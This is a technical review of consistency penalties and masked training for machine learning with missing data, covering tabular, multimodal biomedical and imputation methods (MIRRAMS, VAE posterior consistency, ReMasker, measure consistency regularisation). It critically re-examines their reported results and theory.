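For the third condition, they write I(f(a); f(b)) as H(f(a)) − H(f(a) | f(b)). Late in training, f(a) should be nearly certain and nearly always right. They therefore replace f(a) with its top class ŷ and H(f(a)) with H(Y). Since I(f(a); Y) is H(Y) − H(Y | f(a)), the H(Y) terms cancel and the condition becomes

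H(Y | f(a)) ≈ H(ŷ | f(b))

The first loss already makes the left side small, so the third makes the right side small too, but only for records where the network is confident:

L₃ = −1[max f(a) ≥ 0.95] · log f_ŷ(b)

The total loss is L₁ + 15·L₂ + 15·L₃. L₃ is a prediction consistency penalty. It is the same as FixMatch's loss for unlabelled images, except that it uses masking as the strong distortion.

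Lee and colleagues interpret FixMatch as enforcing similar conditions. Its label loss makes the prediction on the weakly changed image keep the information about the label, and its consistency loss matches this information to what the predictions on the weak and strong copies share. They regard this as a theoretical justification of FixMatch, but the argument assumes a network that is already almost always right, so it doesn't explain how FixMatch reaches that accuracy from a few labels. L₃ also doesn't remove irrelevant information itself, because it only increases what the two predictions share. The predictions exclude irrelevant information because they are close to bare class labels.

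L₃ adds little when every record has a label. If the confident class is correct, L₃ is identical to L₂ and only doubles that record's weight. If the confident class is wrong, L₃ opposes L₂ with equal weight. Lee and colleagues attribute L₃'s benefit to the first case, where they believe the extra weight on confident records passes reliable information to harder ones.

### Tables whose gaps change after training

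Lee and colleagues tested MIRRAMS on ten public two-class data sets of 200 to 45,211 records. The network is a transformer that learns a separate missing-value marker for each variable, so it needs no imputer and its input always shows which values are missing. They deleted 0, 15 or 30 per cent of the values from the training and test data and kept the method's settings the same throughout. The score is AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. CatBoost, like XGBoost, builds its predictions from decision trees. The table shows average AUC in per cent when values were missing at random (MAR).

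| Missing in training | Missing in test | MIRRAMS | XGBoost | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 91.88 | 91.17 | 89.84 |
| 0% | 15% | 89.26 | 82.33 | 87.19 |
| 0% | 30% | 87.58 | 75.33 | 83.96 |
| 15% | 0% | 90.14 | 90.31 | 88.89 |
| 15% | 30% | 87.50 | 86.29 | 84.32 |
| 30% | 30% | 87.08 | 86.16 | 85.62 |

MIRRAMS's 12-point lead over XGBoost in the third row is mostly due to XGBoost having seen no missing values in training. With 15 per cent of its training values missing, XGBoost scored 86.29 on the same kind of test, only about a point below MIRRAMS. The comparison does not include XGBoost trained on deliberately masked records, though this would be easy to do. The results were similar when missingness depended on the unseen values (MNAR). After training on complete data, MIRRAMS scored 87.86 with 30 per cent of test values missing, compared with 75.22 for XGBoost and 83.00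 for CatBoost.

MIRRAMS had the best MAR and MNAR averages in every row except the fourth, where it came second to XGBoost. It lost more often on individual data sets. On complete census data (adult), XGBoost scored 92.79 and MIRRAMS 92.19. On arcene, which has 783 features and 200 records, TabTransformer scored 87.42 and MIRRAMS 80.63 when the training data were complete and the test data had 30 per cent MAR missingness. Arcene's test set has only 40 records, so its results are very noisy.

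### Removing one loss at a time

With complete training and test data, MIRRAMS's average AUC fell from 91.88 to 90.81 without the masked classification loss and to 91.35 without the agreement term. Both losses seem to help, but the difference from the agreement term is within the noise. Over three runs, the full method's standard deviation was 6.8 points on arcene and 6.2 on arrhythmia, both small data sets. If the runs vary independently, these two data sets alone give the average over all ten a standard error of about 0.5 points, as large as the apparent gain from the agreement term.

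A second, more informative set of experiments covers three data sets: adult, htru2 (detecting pulsars) and qsar_bio (predicting whether chemicals biodegrade). The table shows AUC with 15 per cent of the training values missing not at random (MNAR). "No extra masking" means all three losses used the record as observed.

| Data set, missing in test | No extra masking | Agreement only | Masked labels only | Both |
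|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult, 15% | 90.67 | 90.25 | 91.10 | 91.14 |
| adult, 30% | 88.70 | 88.17 | 89.73 | 89.74 |
| htru2, 15% | 97.29 | 96.88 | 97.39 | 97.45 |
| htru2, 30% | 96.56 | 96.20 | 97.02 | 97.11 |
| qsar_bio, 15% | 88.28 | 87.64 | 89.69 | 89.73 |
| qsar_bio, 30% | 85.16 | 83.23 | 88.18 | 88.42 |

Masked training with labels raised AUC by 0.10 to 3.02 points compared with no extra masking. The agreement term added a further 0.01 to 0.24 points. Choosing a better masking rate could raise AUC by more than the agreement term did. On qsar_bio with 30 per cent of test values missing, masking 30 per cent of values instead of 20 per cent raised AUC from 88.42 to 89.33.

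When used without masked labels, the agreement term did worse than no extra masking in all six rows. In this variant, it has 15 times the weight of the only remaining label loss, so the network may mostly be reinforcing its early mistakes.

The agreement term should help more when labels are missing, because it is the only one of the three losses that can use unlabelled records. Lee and colleagues removed 15 or 30 per cent of the training labels and compared MIRRAMS with SAINT, a transformer with a similar architecture that also uses contrastive pretraining. They report that MIRRAMS had the higher average AUC throughout, but arcene has a large influence on these averages. With 15 per cent of the labels missing and 15 per cent MAR missingness in both training and test data, the averages over ten datasets are 88.6 for MIRRAMS and 87.7 for SAINT. Without arcene, they are 88.3 and 89.2. On adult,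 MIRRAMS led SAINT when all labels were present but fell behind in every setting once 15 per cent of them were missing. The paper has no ablation for missing labels, so the agreement term may still have helped, but these results give little reason to think so.

### Cancer records with whole data types missing

In medical data, a whole type of measurement is often missing. Dong (2026), in *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning*, studied this with data from 875 breast cancer patients, 263 of them in the test set. The records contain 1,000 measurements of mRNA, which reflect how active genes are; 1,000 of DNA methylation, chemical marks that influence gene activity; and 503 of miRNA, small molecules that regulate genes. The task is to classify each tumour into one of five molecular subtypes.

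As in CRIB, the network represents each patient by a normal distribution, here with 32 dimensions, and a compression term discourages it from keeping unnecessary information. The consistency penalty compares the distribution from all three data types with the one from a subset S:

γ · Σ_S KL( q(z | all types) ‖ q(z | types in S) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the second distribution accounts for draws from the first. In one dimension, with mean μ and standard deviation σ for the complete record and μ_S and σ_S for the incomplete one, it equals

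log(σ_S/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ_S)²)/(2σ_S²) − ½

Suppose the complete record gives μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, while the incomplete record gives a mean of 0. If the incomplete record's standard deviation is also 0.5, the penalty is 2.0. If it widens to about 1.1, the penalty falls to 0.8. The network can therefore reduce the penalty by predicting a wider distribution when it is uncertain, whereas the squared distance between the means would be 1 in both cases. Dong chose the order of the two distributions for this reason, since the reverse order would favor a narrow distribution around one possibility. The network also can't reduce the penalty by rescaling its outputs, because dividing all the means and standard deviations by ten leaves the penalty unchanged.

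Dong compared three networks: one without protection, one trained with whole data types set to zero with probability 0.3, and one with the KL penalty at γ = 0.05. The table shows AUC in per cent.

| Available data | Standard | Random removal | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 93.0 | 94.5 | 93.9 |
| mRNA + methylation | 96.3 | 96.3 | 96.4 |
| mRNA + miRNA | 91.3 | 90.2 | 89.4 |
| Methylation + miRNA | 72.5 | 89.9 | 85.1 |
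| mRNA only | 96.5 | 95.5 | 95.8 |
| Methylation only | 82.0 | 92.4 | 91.1 |
| miRNA only | 66.8 | 79.6 | 76.8 |

Without mRNA, the penalty greatly improved on the standard network, but random removal did better in all three cases. The difference was largest with methylation and miRNA, at 4.8 points. With mRNA present, the methods were within a point of each other. The paper's text seems to attribute an AUC of 89.9 to the penalty, but the table lists that score for random removal.

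Dong suggests that random removal acts as an implicit regulariser that is easier to optimise than the KL penalty, and recommends work on better penalties and schedules. A simpler explanation is that only random removal trains the network to predict labels from incomplete records. The penalty's objective computes the label loss on complete records alone, so the network learns about incomplete ones only by matching its representation of each one to that of the complete record.

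That representation is also hard to match. The standard network depended almost entirely on mRNA, as expected, because gene expression largely defines the subtypes. When Dong removed each data type in turn, removing mRNA accounted for 92 per cent of the total AUC lost. To match that representation from miRNA alone, the network has to infer details of the missing mRNA, which is harder than inferring one of five subtypes.

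Adding miRNA lowered AUC in all three networks, whether the other input was mRNA, methylation or both, so the complete record was not the best input. Yet miRNA does contain useful information. In a separate cross-validated test, a classifier trained only on miRNA reached 90.9 per cent, compared with 79.6 for the network trained with random removal when it was given miRNA alone. The test used different splits of the patients, but a gap of 11 points suggests that neither kind of training makes good use of miRNA. A hospital that often has only miRNA results might do better with a separate model for them.

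Dong also reports that in a pretrained network, the penalty reduced the average AUC lost to missing data types by 37 per cent, from 7.8 to 4.9 points. The baseline network had no protection against missing data, so the result doesn't show whether random removal would have done as well.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

MIRRAMS did slightly better with its penalty than without it, while the cancer network did worse with a penalty than with random removal. These comparisons differ because Lee and colleagues added a penalty to masked training with labels, while Dong used a penalty in place of it. The MIRRAMS experiments also include a comparison like Dong's, between the agreement term alone and masked training with labels alone. Masked training with labels did better in all six cases, by 0.5 to 5.0 points, so the two studies' results agree on this comparison.

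The KL penalty is also stricter. MIRRAMS only requires the masked record to yield the same class as the confident prediction, and it ignores uncertain predictions. The KL penalty requires agreement on a 32-dimensional distribution for every patient, including details that don't affect the subtype.

The patterns of missing values make this difference more important. When a table is missing scattered values, related ones often remain, so the network can still infer much of what it would have predicted from the whole record. When a cancer record is missing its mRNA data, it lacks 1,000 related measurements at once.

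The tuning may have put the KL penalty at a disadvantage. Dong gives results for three removal rates but only one penalty weight. Lee and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 20 for the agreement term and found that the choice made little difference. A better weight might well narrow the gap in the cancer data, but training would still apply no label loss to incomplete records.

### Masked labels with and without a penalty

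*Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (Palo, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison missing from the cancer study. Its network predicts whether hospital patients will die within 48 hours, using structured records, physiological time series, chest X-rays and clinical text. The network makes a separate estimate from each data type and combines those available, so it needs no imputation.

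During masked training, half of the records kept all four data types and the rest lost one, two or three. The label loss applied to all records. The penalty was the squared distance between the prediction from an incomplete record and the prediction from the complete one, which served as a fixed target. Masked training raised AUC on validation data from 78.56 to 81.20 per cent, averaged over five runs, and adding the penalty brought it to 81.04. The drop is too small to show that the penalty did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

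The penalty's weight of 0.1 may have been too small. If the network's predictions are probabilities, a difference of 0.2 between the two predictions would add only 0.004 to the loss. Palo and colleagues kept the penalty in their final model anyway.

Two smaller ablations are also inconclusive. In *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026), removing the masking raised the mean absolute error by 0.0095, and removing the consistency loss raised it by about 0.005. Both increases were similar to the variation between runs. *When Does Self-Supervised Pretraining Help Tabular Models?* (2026) tested pretrained networks on four tables with labels for only 10 per cent of the records, where a penalty ought to help most. Removing the consistency loss raised AUC by 0.3 points on average (p = 0.625). With only four tables, the experiment could have missed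 a modest effect in either direction.

*Co-Learning for Missing Arbitrary Modalities in Multi-modal Classification* (2026) reports more favourable results. A contrastive loss between data types mattered most, followed by a loss that transfers predictions between networks or from fuller inputs to reduced ones. In one version of the method, the contrastive and other feature losses mattered most when few data types were missing, and the prediction loss mattered most when many were missing. This is consistent with features being hard to match when the remaining data lack the information needed to produce them.

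The largest reported gain over random removal comes from *Robust Multimodal Learning via Cross-Modal Proxy Tokens* (2025), which trains tokens to stand in for a missing data type and uses an alignment loss to match them to the real data. On a film data set with all images missing, this method performed 11.55 per cent better than random removal. But the random-removal network had no such tokens, so the gain may come from the tokens rather than the alignment loss.

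## Consistency penalties that train the imputer itself

In the experiments on tables and cancer records, a consistency penalty added little to masked training with labels. Those penalties made a predictor more tolerant of missing data. A penalty can also train the imputer to make fewer errors. This needs no labels, because any observed value can be hidden and used as a target.

Consistency penalties that train the imputer come in two main forms. One compares an incomplete record with the same record with more values missing. The other compares a set of imputed records with a set of complete ones, so it can use records whose missing values are unknown.

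### Comparing a record with less of itself

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of networks that can impute missing values and indicate how uncertain those values are. From the values present in a record, the encoder computes a probability distribution over a few hidden variables, z. This distribution is called the encoder posterior, after the Bayesian term for the distribution of an unknown quantity given the data. The decoder turns a value of z into predictions for all the features, including the missing ones. Drawing z from the encoder posterior and decoding it gives one imputation of the record. Repeated draws give different imputations, which should vary more when the observed values leave the missing ones more uncertain.

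Ordinary VAE training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which rewards reconstructing the observed values and penalises encoder posteriors that stray far from a fixed prior distribution. The ELBO does not link the posterior for a record to the posterior for the same record with fewer values. In *Posterior Consistency for Missing Data in Variational Autoencoders*, by Timur Sudak and Sebastian Tschiatschek, two VAEs without a consistency penalty completed an image whose upper part was missing in almost the same way on every draw, while a VAE with the penalty produced several plausible completions. *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods for Missing Covariates* (2026) warns that draws from VAEs may understate the true variability, especially under MNAR.

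To create a second view, Sudak and Tschiatschek remove each observed feature with a fixed probability and make a new random selection at every training step. Let Q be the features originally observed, P the ones that remain and R the ones just removed. The obvious penalty is the KL divergence between the two encoder posteriors, KL( q(z | x_Q) ‖ q(z | x_P) ), as in Dong's cancer study. But x_Q contains more information than x_P, so the two posteriors should usually differ. If values are missing completely at random, Bayes' rule gives the correct relationship:

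p(z | x_Q) = p(z | x_P) · p(x_R | z) · p(x_P)/p(x_Q)

The factor p(x_R | z) favours values of z that explain the removed features well, and the final ratio makes the probabilities add up to one. Sudak and Tschiatschek penalise departures from this relationship rather than from equality:

KL( q(z | x_Q) ‖ q(z | x_P) ) − E log p(x_R | z) − log [ p(x_P)/p(x_Q) ]

where E is an average over draws of z from q(z | x_Q).

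For example, suppose z has prior mean 0 and variance 1, and two readings each equal z plus independent noise of variance 1. If the first reading is 1, the exact posterior has mean 0.5 and variance 0.5. If the second is 2, the exact posterior given both has mean 1 and variance 1/3. The KL divergence between these two posteriors is 0.286. The other two terms add up to −0.286, so the full penalty is zero, as it should be when both posteriors are exact. A penalty on the KL divergence alone would push the encoder away from these exact posteriors.

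### What the penalty trains

The ratio p(x_P)/p(x_Q) is too hard to compute, so Sudak and Tschiatschek replace its logarithm with the difference between the two ELBOs. With a penalty weight of λ, the quantity that training maximises can then be rearranged as

(1 − λ)·ELBO_Q + λ·[ ELBO_P + E log p(x_R | z) − KL( q(z | x_Q) ‖ q(z | x_P) ) ]

The last two terms approximate a lower bound on log p(x_R | x_P), which measures how well the model predicts the removed values from the remaining ones. The penalty therefore makes two posteriors compatible and also trains the VAE directly on imputation, the task that the experiments test.

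The rearrangement also shows that the ELBO of the record as observed drops out of the objective at a weight of 1 and has a negative sign at larger weights. Yet for the three main types of VAE, tuning selected the largest weight tried, 1.5, in 20 of 27 settings. Training on the reduced records seems to have been more useful than the original objective.

The table shows the root-mean-square error (RMSE) of the imputed values when 30 per cent of values were missing completely at random. All features ranged from 0 to 1. The data sets describe house prices, wines and the energy efficiency of buildings. The first type of VAE replaces missing inputs with zeros, the second adds a missingness indicator, and the third processes only the observed features.

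| Type of VAE | Data set | Ordinary training | Extra masking alone | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Housing | 0.1976 | 0.1967 | 0.1874 |
| Zeros | Wine | 0.1265 | 0.1289 | 0.1238 |
| Zeros | Energy | 0.2846 | 0.2754 | 0.2596 |
| Zeros and indicator | Housing | 0.1892 | 0.1863 | 0.1758 |
| Zeros and indicator | Wine | 0.1272 | 0.1278 | 0.1235 |
| Zeros and indicator | Energy | 0.2560 | 0.2611 | 0.2471 |
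| Observed features only | Housing | 0.1837 | 0.1861 | 0.1739 |
| Observed features only | Wine | 0.1272 | 0.1300 | 0.1245 |
| Observed features only | Energy | 0.2592 | 0.2698 | 0.2435 |

The penalty reduced the error by 3 to 10 per cent compared with extra masking alone, which was worse than ordinary training in six of the nine cases. With 70 per cent of values missing, the penalty still gave the lowest error in all nine cases, but the error was only 0.3 to 5 per cent lower than with extra masking.

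However, extra masking was a weak baseline. Its removal rate varied at random between 0 and 70 per cent, whereas Sudak and Tschiatschek tuned the consistency penalty's removal rate and weight for each model and data set. Extra masking also appears to train the VAE only to reconstruct the values that remain, not to predict the removed ones. A fairer control would train the VAE to predict the removed values from the reduced record without comparing the posteriors. Without that control, the gain could come from training directly on imputation rather than from consistency.

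The results for other VAEs were mixed. Adding the penalty to MIWAE, which uses many draws of z to tighten the ELBO, reduced the error on concrete data from 0.276 to 0.205 but raised it on yeast data from 0.110 to 0.120. The paper gives the missing rate for this test as both 30 and 50 per cent. VAEs with a more flexible posterior improved by only about 2 per cent on the wine and energy data.

Whether the penalty helped depended on which values were removed. On the housing data, random removal reduced the error of the zero-filling VAE from 0.198 to 0.187. When Sudak and Tschiatschek removed values that exceeded a threshold based on the mean or variance, the error was 0.200 to 0.203, slightly worse than with no penalty. The real gaps in this test were random, so the gaps created by thresholding did not resemble them.

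The reverse mismatch was less harmful. In the MNAR test, every value above its feature's mean was missing, while the extra removal was still random. The penalty still reduced the error on all six data sets, from 0.246 to 0.168 on banknotes but only from 0.1363 to 0.1351 on yeast. Here the model also explicitly represented the missingness mechanism, which may have made the mismatch less important. The model was tested on the same records it was trained on, so the results are little evidence of how it would perform on new ones.

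### Choosing what to measure next

A well-calibrated posterior can also help decide which missing value is most worth measuring. For example, a doctor who wants to predict one quantity, the target, might next order the test expected to reveal the most about it. For each candidate test, the VAE can estimate how far its posterior would move on average once the result was known, then subtract the movement that would still occur if the target were already known. The remainder is the test's expected information about the target.

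Both estimates compare posteriors for records that differ by one feature, so inconsistent posteriors can lead to poor choices. Sudak and Tschiatschek started with no observed features, added them one at a time and measured the error in the target after each step. On some data sets, extra masking alone gave the lowest error at first, but it generally did worse than ordinary training once enough features had been added. The VAEs with the penalty had lower error than those with extra masking after the first few steps, and lower error than almost all the ordinary VAEs throughout.

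This could mean only that the penalised VAEs predicted better from whatever features they had. Sudak and Tschiatschek therefore gave ordinary VAEs the features that the penalised VAEs had selected. This reduced the error for some types of VAE, which is modest evidence that the penalty also improved the selection.

### ReMasker and alignment without a penalty

An imputer's representations can also become more consistent without a loss term that compares them. *ReMasker* (Du, Melis and Wang, 2023) hides some of the observed values in an incomplete table and trains a transformer to reconstruct them. The encoder receives only the visible values, and the decoder fills in the rest. After training, the same network predicts the values that were missing from the start.

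Du and colleagues argue that this reconstruction loss implicitly aligns representations. Suppose a second decoder could perfectly recover the hidden values from a representation of those values alone. The reconstruction error would then equal the distance between two decoded representations, one computed from the visible values and one from the hidden values. Reducing the error brings the decoded representations closer together, but the two decoders may differ, so the representations themselves need not be close.

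They also measured similarity directly on a table of letter-recognition data, using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two sets of representations arrange the same records. The similarity between the representations of complete and incomplete inputs rose steadily during training at every missing rate they tried. CKA ignores rotation and overall scale, so this does not show that the vectors became equal. It also does not show that alignment caused the better imputation, since a network that learns to infer missing values will probably represent complete and incomplete records more similarly anyway.

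Hiding too few values makes the reconstruction task too easy, and hiding too many makes it impossible. On the letter data, the RMSE was 0.067 when Du and colleagues hid 10 per cent of the observed values, 0.055 at 50 per cent and 0.091 at 70 per cent. Hiding values at random worked best when the values that were actually missing were random too. Under MAR, some features are always present, and random hiding selects them too often, although the network will never have to impute them.

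ReMasker and Sudak and Tschiatschek's penalty are now mainly of historical interest as imputers. *To Predict or Not To Predict?* (2024) kept most of ReMasker's training procedure but changed the loss and adapted the masking to how often each column is observed. Its method outperformed ReMasker under MNAR. *CACTI* (2025) masks training records with patterns of real gaps copied from other records. Refining this copying improved imputation R² over simple copying by 6.7 per cent under MNAR but only 2.1 per cent under MCAR. Both methods are designed to make the gaps created in training more like real ones, which seems more promising than adding another term that compares representations.

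### Matching whole data sets

Hiding observed values teaches an imputer nothing directly about values that were never recorded. Measure consistency regularisation, the method that Wang and Shahrampour analyse, uses incomplete records in a different way. It starts with n complete records (x, z) and m partial records that contain only x. In this method, z stands for the missing features rather than hidden variables. An imputer f predicts z from x, and training minimises

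average error on complete records + λ · max over g of | average g(x, z) − average g(x, f(x)) |

The first average inside the bars is over the complete records, and the second is over the imputed partial records. The function g is a second network, the critic, which assigns a number to each record. Training adjusts the critic to make the averages as different as possible and the imputer to make them similar. If complete records show high blood pressure mainly in older patients but the imputer also gives it to young ones, a critic can score young patients with high blood pressure differently from other records, which makes the two averages differ.

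Because the penalty compares only averages, it can be computed without the true z for a partial record, but it cannot measure whether a particular imputation is right. In the two-feature example from the first section, random draws matched the true distribution exactly but had twice the squared error of the conditional mean.

Wang and Shahrampour show that a perfect match identifies the correct imputer if x fully determines z and the critic can detect every difference. The first condition is demanding because real observed features rarely determine the missing ones completely.

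They also give an example in which matching data sets works but comparing a record with itself does not. The only complete record has x = 0 and z = 0, and the only partial record has x = 1. Two imputers reproduce the complete record, but one fills in z = 0 for the partial record and the other fills in z = 1. Both can be stable under small perturbations, so a penalty on instability cannot distinguish them. The distance between the data sets is 1 for the first imputer and √2 for the second, so matching selects z = 0.

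In the example, z = 0 happens to be correct. If the true value were 1, matching would favor the wrong imputer for the same reason. Wang and Shahrampour accept that the example does not show matching to be better in general. The penalty adds the assumption that partial records resemble complete ones, and it is only as reliable as that assumption.

### What the theorems guarantee

Wang and Shahrampour's theorems concern the distance between true and imputed records in the whole population, as measured by the best critic. They compare how far this distance might exceed the lowest value that the imputer's architecture allows. The first theorem describes perfect training under four assumptions:

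- The data have a limited range, and small changes in a record cannot change the critic's output too sharply.
- The imputer can reproduce every complete record exactly.
- At least one imputer that does so also brings the imputed partial records as close to the complete ones as the architecture allows.
- At least one such imputer does the same when the complete and partial records are pooled.

With high probability, the excess distance without the penalty is then at most S + A, where S and A both depend on the number of complete records, n. With the penalty, it is at most S plus the smaller of A and B, where B depends on the total number of records, including the m partial ones. Under the usual assumption about how such terms shrink, A is proportional to 1/√n and B to 2/√(m + n), so the penalty lowers the bound when m > 3n. With 100 complete records, the bound is lower if there are more than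 300 partial records, and B is half of A if there are 1,500. Adding partial records doesn't change S.

These are upper bounds, so an imputer with a smaller bound can still have a larger actual error. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that adding the penalty improves imputation.

The second theorem allows imperfect training and drops the last three assumptions. Instead, it assumes that both imputers reach the same error on the complete records, and that a small error there keeps the distance small too. The bound with the penalty now includes an extra cost:

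m/(m + n) · (ε_d + ξ)

Here ε_d is the distance that better optimisation could still remove. The term ξ is the smallest distance between the two data sets that any imputer of this type could achieve, and it is large if their observed features differ. With 100 complete and 900 partial records, the bound includes 90 per cent of each term. Adding partial records reduces the uncertainty of a small sample but gives these two terms more weight. If optimisation is poor or the data sets are too different, the advantage of adding partial records disappears.

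### Checking whether the penalty can help

ε_d cannot be observed directly during training, but the duality gap gives an upper limit on it. To compute the gap, one trains the critic further with the imputer fixed, to see how large the distance could become, then trains the imputer further with the original critic fixed, to see how small it could become. The gap is the first distance minus the second. If further training changes the distance little in both cases, the gap is small and so is ε_d.

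Wang and Shahrampour continue training until the duality gap falls below a threshold. The threshold depends on the two sample sizes, the range of the data, the remaining error on complete records and an estimate of ξ. The gap is never negative, so a well-trained imputer cannot meet this condition if the threshold is negative when the remaining error is close to zero. They check for this before training, and a negative threshold is a reason not to use the penalty.

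To test this preliminary check, they shifted the partial records by nine different amounts and ran each case five times. The check correctly predicted whether the penalty would reduce the error in 40 of the 45 runs. Always using the penalty would have been the right choice in 32. In four of the 13 runs where the penalty did not help, the check wrongly predicted that it would.

A more serious weakness is that the estimate of ξ compares only the observed features, while the difference may be in the missing ones. If people with high incomes leave the income question blank but otherwise resemble those who answer it, the estimate does not detect the difference. The penalty would then pull their imputed incomes towards the lower incomes of the people who answered. The 45 runs did not test this case, because the shifts were visible in the observed features.

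The duality gap was a better guide to when to stop training. In an experiment with 100 complete and 2,000 partial records, the penalty first increased the test error and later reduced it. On average, the gap fell below the threshold at about the time the imputer with the penalty began to clearly outperform the one without it, so stopping earlier would have lost the benefit.

The gains were small, even though the artificial data suited the method because a fixed network computed z from x without noise. With 10 complete records, RMSE fell by less than 1 per cent, which was indistinguishable from zero. With 100 complete records and 20 times as many partial ones, it fell by 4.3 per cent. Larger imputers reduced RMSE by up to 5 per cent. Changing λ from 0.002 to 1 had no clear effect.

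### Five reconstruction tasks

Wang and Shahrampour then tried the penalty on five more realistic tasks. Two required the imputer to reconstruct the lower half of an image from the upper half. The other three required it to infer heart signals from electrical measurements of the chest and skin (Activity), optical satellite measurements from radar (Crop), and the accessibility of a simulated cell's DNA from its gene activity (scMultiSim).

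The table gives the RMSE without a penalty and with three ways of comparing data sets. GAIN, an older method, uses a critic that classifies records as real or imputed. Optimal transport pairs imputed records with complete ones to minimise the total squared distance between them, and penalises that distance.

| Task | No penalty | Neural critic | GAIN | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.0447 | 0.0446 | 0.0446 | 0.0440 |
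| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.0487 | 0.0461 | 0.0534 | 0.0461 |
| Activity | 0.7863 | 0.7523 | 0.7501 | 0.7134 |
| Crop | 0.5545 | 0.5538 | 0.5633 | 0.5438 |
| scMultiSim | 0.3742 | 0.3582 | 0.4483 | 0.3503 |

The neural critic reduced the error by 2.9 per cent on average, but hardly at all on MNIST and Crop. GAIN increased it by 5.2 per cent on average and by 20 per cent on scMultiSim. Optimal transport reduced it most, by 4.9 per cent on average. Its penalty took 3 to 18 times as long to compute as the neural critic's, but less than 80 seconds per task, so at this scale there is little reason to prefer the critic.

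Part of the improvement may have come from longer training. On Activity and scMultiSim, the imputers with a penalty trained for up to 750 rounds and those without one for 500. On the three tasks with equal limits, the neural critic made a clear difference only on CIFAR-10. The results also didn't follow the rule that m should exceed 3n. MNIST and Crop had five times as many partial as complete records and gained almost nothing, while scMultiSim gained 4.3 per cent with only 1.5 times as many.

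RMSE is also an odd way to score a method that matches distributions, because it favours conditional means over random draws (*How to rank imputation methods?*, 2025). *Do we Need Dozens of Methods for Real World Missing Value Imputation?* (2025) calls it paradoxical to design a method to recover the distribution and then advertise its low RMSE. In *Emputation* (2026), for example, the imputer missForest had a low RMSE but matched the true distribution less well than the paper's own method in most settings. The criticism applies to half-hidden photographs, which have many plausible completions, but not to the noiseless artificial data, where the best imputer scores best on both RMSE and distributional match.

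A lower RMSE is at least relevant to prediction, but gains of this size would probably make little difference. If an imputer explains half the variance of the missing values, a 5 per cent reduction in RMSE raises its R² from 0.50 to about 0.55. In Le Morvan and Varoquaux's experiments on tabular data, an improvement of that size typically raised prediction R² by 0.005 or less.

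## When the representation should change as information arrives

No imputer can supply information that the observed values lack. A doctor who orders a blood test expects the result to change the estimate of the patient's risk, and a good model should change its estimate too. The main objection to a representation consistency penalty is that it rewards the model for responding the same way before and after the test.

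Theoretical work on predicting from imputed data supports the objection. A 2026 method is meant to address it by letting predictions change when a value becomes known, as long as the expected change is zero.

### Where imputed and complete records need different answers

In *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021) studied the usual procedure of imputing first and then training a predictor on the completed records. They proved that with unlimited data and a flexible enough predictor, almost any smooth imputation rule leads to the best possible predictions, however inaccurate the imputed values are. The result holds for every missingness mechanism, including missing not at random (MNAR).

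The proof is geometric. With three features, complete records fill a three-dimensional space. Records with one missing value lie on a surface, because the imputed value is a function of the other two, and records with two missing values lie on a curve. For almost all imputation rules, two such surfaces meet only along curves, which contain a negligible share of the records. A record's position therefore shows which values were missing, so the predictor can apply a different rule to each pattern of missing values.

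These rules have to fit together into one function, which can be hard to learn even if the imputer is perfect. Suppose the imputer fills in the conditional mean of x2, and a complete record has the same value. The two inputs are identical, but the prediction for the imputed record should average over all plausible values of x2. If the outcome is the square of x2, the best prediction in the two-feature example from the first section is 0.36 higher for the imputed record than for the complete one. Imputed records lie on the surface where x2 equals its conditional mean, and complete records just beside it need the lower prediction, so the best function jumps there. Le Morvan and colleagues proved that with conditional means, no continuous function can be optimal unless the function that is right for complete records is also right for imputed ones, as it is when the outcome is linear.

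A network could ignore the jump and apply the complete-data function to every input. The error is small if the function is nearly linear or if the observed values almost determine the missing ones. A consistency penalty pushes the network towards this solution because it penalises the difference in response that the jump requires.

Another option is to change the imputed value. If the outcome is x1² + x2² and the two inputs have correlation ρ, imputing a missing x2 as √(ρ²x1² + 1 − ρ²) makes the complete-data function return the correct expected outcome. With ρ = 0.8 and x1 = 0, this rule fills in 0.6, although the most likely value of x2 is 0. For some outcomes, no continuous rule of this kind exists.

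In simulations, the jumps did less harm than one might expect from the theory. Le Morvan and colleagues generated 100,000 training records with 50 features and deleted half the values. A network trained on records imputed with the exact conditional means came close to the best possible accuracy in every setting, even though such a network can only learn continuous functions. Applying the true complete-data function to the same inputs did much worse when the function was strongly curved and the features were weakly correlated. Training can therefore adapt a predictor to imputed records quite well. NeuMiss, which trains its imputation layers together with the predictor, was the best of the methods that were not given the true distribution.

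### Imputed values that give themselves away

Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet, in *Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data*, worked out what a flexible predictor learns when one feature is sometimes missing and a fixed rule fills in the value μ. For a record that shows μ, the prediction approaches

α · (best prediction if the value is missing) + (1 − α) · (best prediction if the true value is μ)

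with α = η/(η + p). Here η is the probability that the value is missing and p is the probability that it is present and equal to μ, both given the other features. α is therefore the probability that a record showing μ has an imputed value.

Suppose smoking status is missing in 20 per cent of records and recorded as "non-smoker" in 40 per cent. If the imputer fills every gap with "non-smoker", α is 0.2/0.6, or one third, and the prediction for patients with unknown status is mostly the one for real non-smokers. If "unknown" is its own category, p is zero, α is 1 and the prediction is right. For a continuous feature, imputing a constant such as the mean also marks the gap. An earlier version of this work, *Beyond Impute-Then-Regress* by Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet (2021), recommends imputed values that are "as conspicuous as possible".

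A consistency penalty discourages the representation from changing as information arrives, which matters most when the absence of a value is itself informative. In an extreme example from Bertsimas and colleagues, a yes-or-no feature is identical to the outcome. If the feature is missing exactly when the answer is yes, a model can still predict the outcome perfectly. If half the values are missing at random instead, the mean squared error is at least 1/8.

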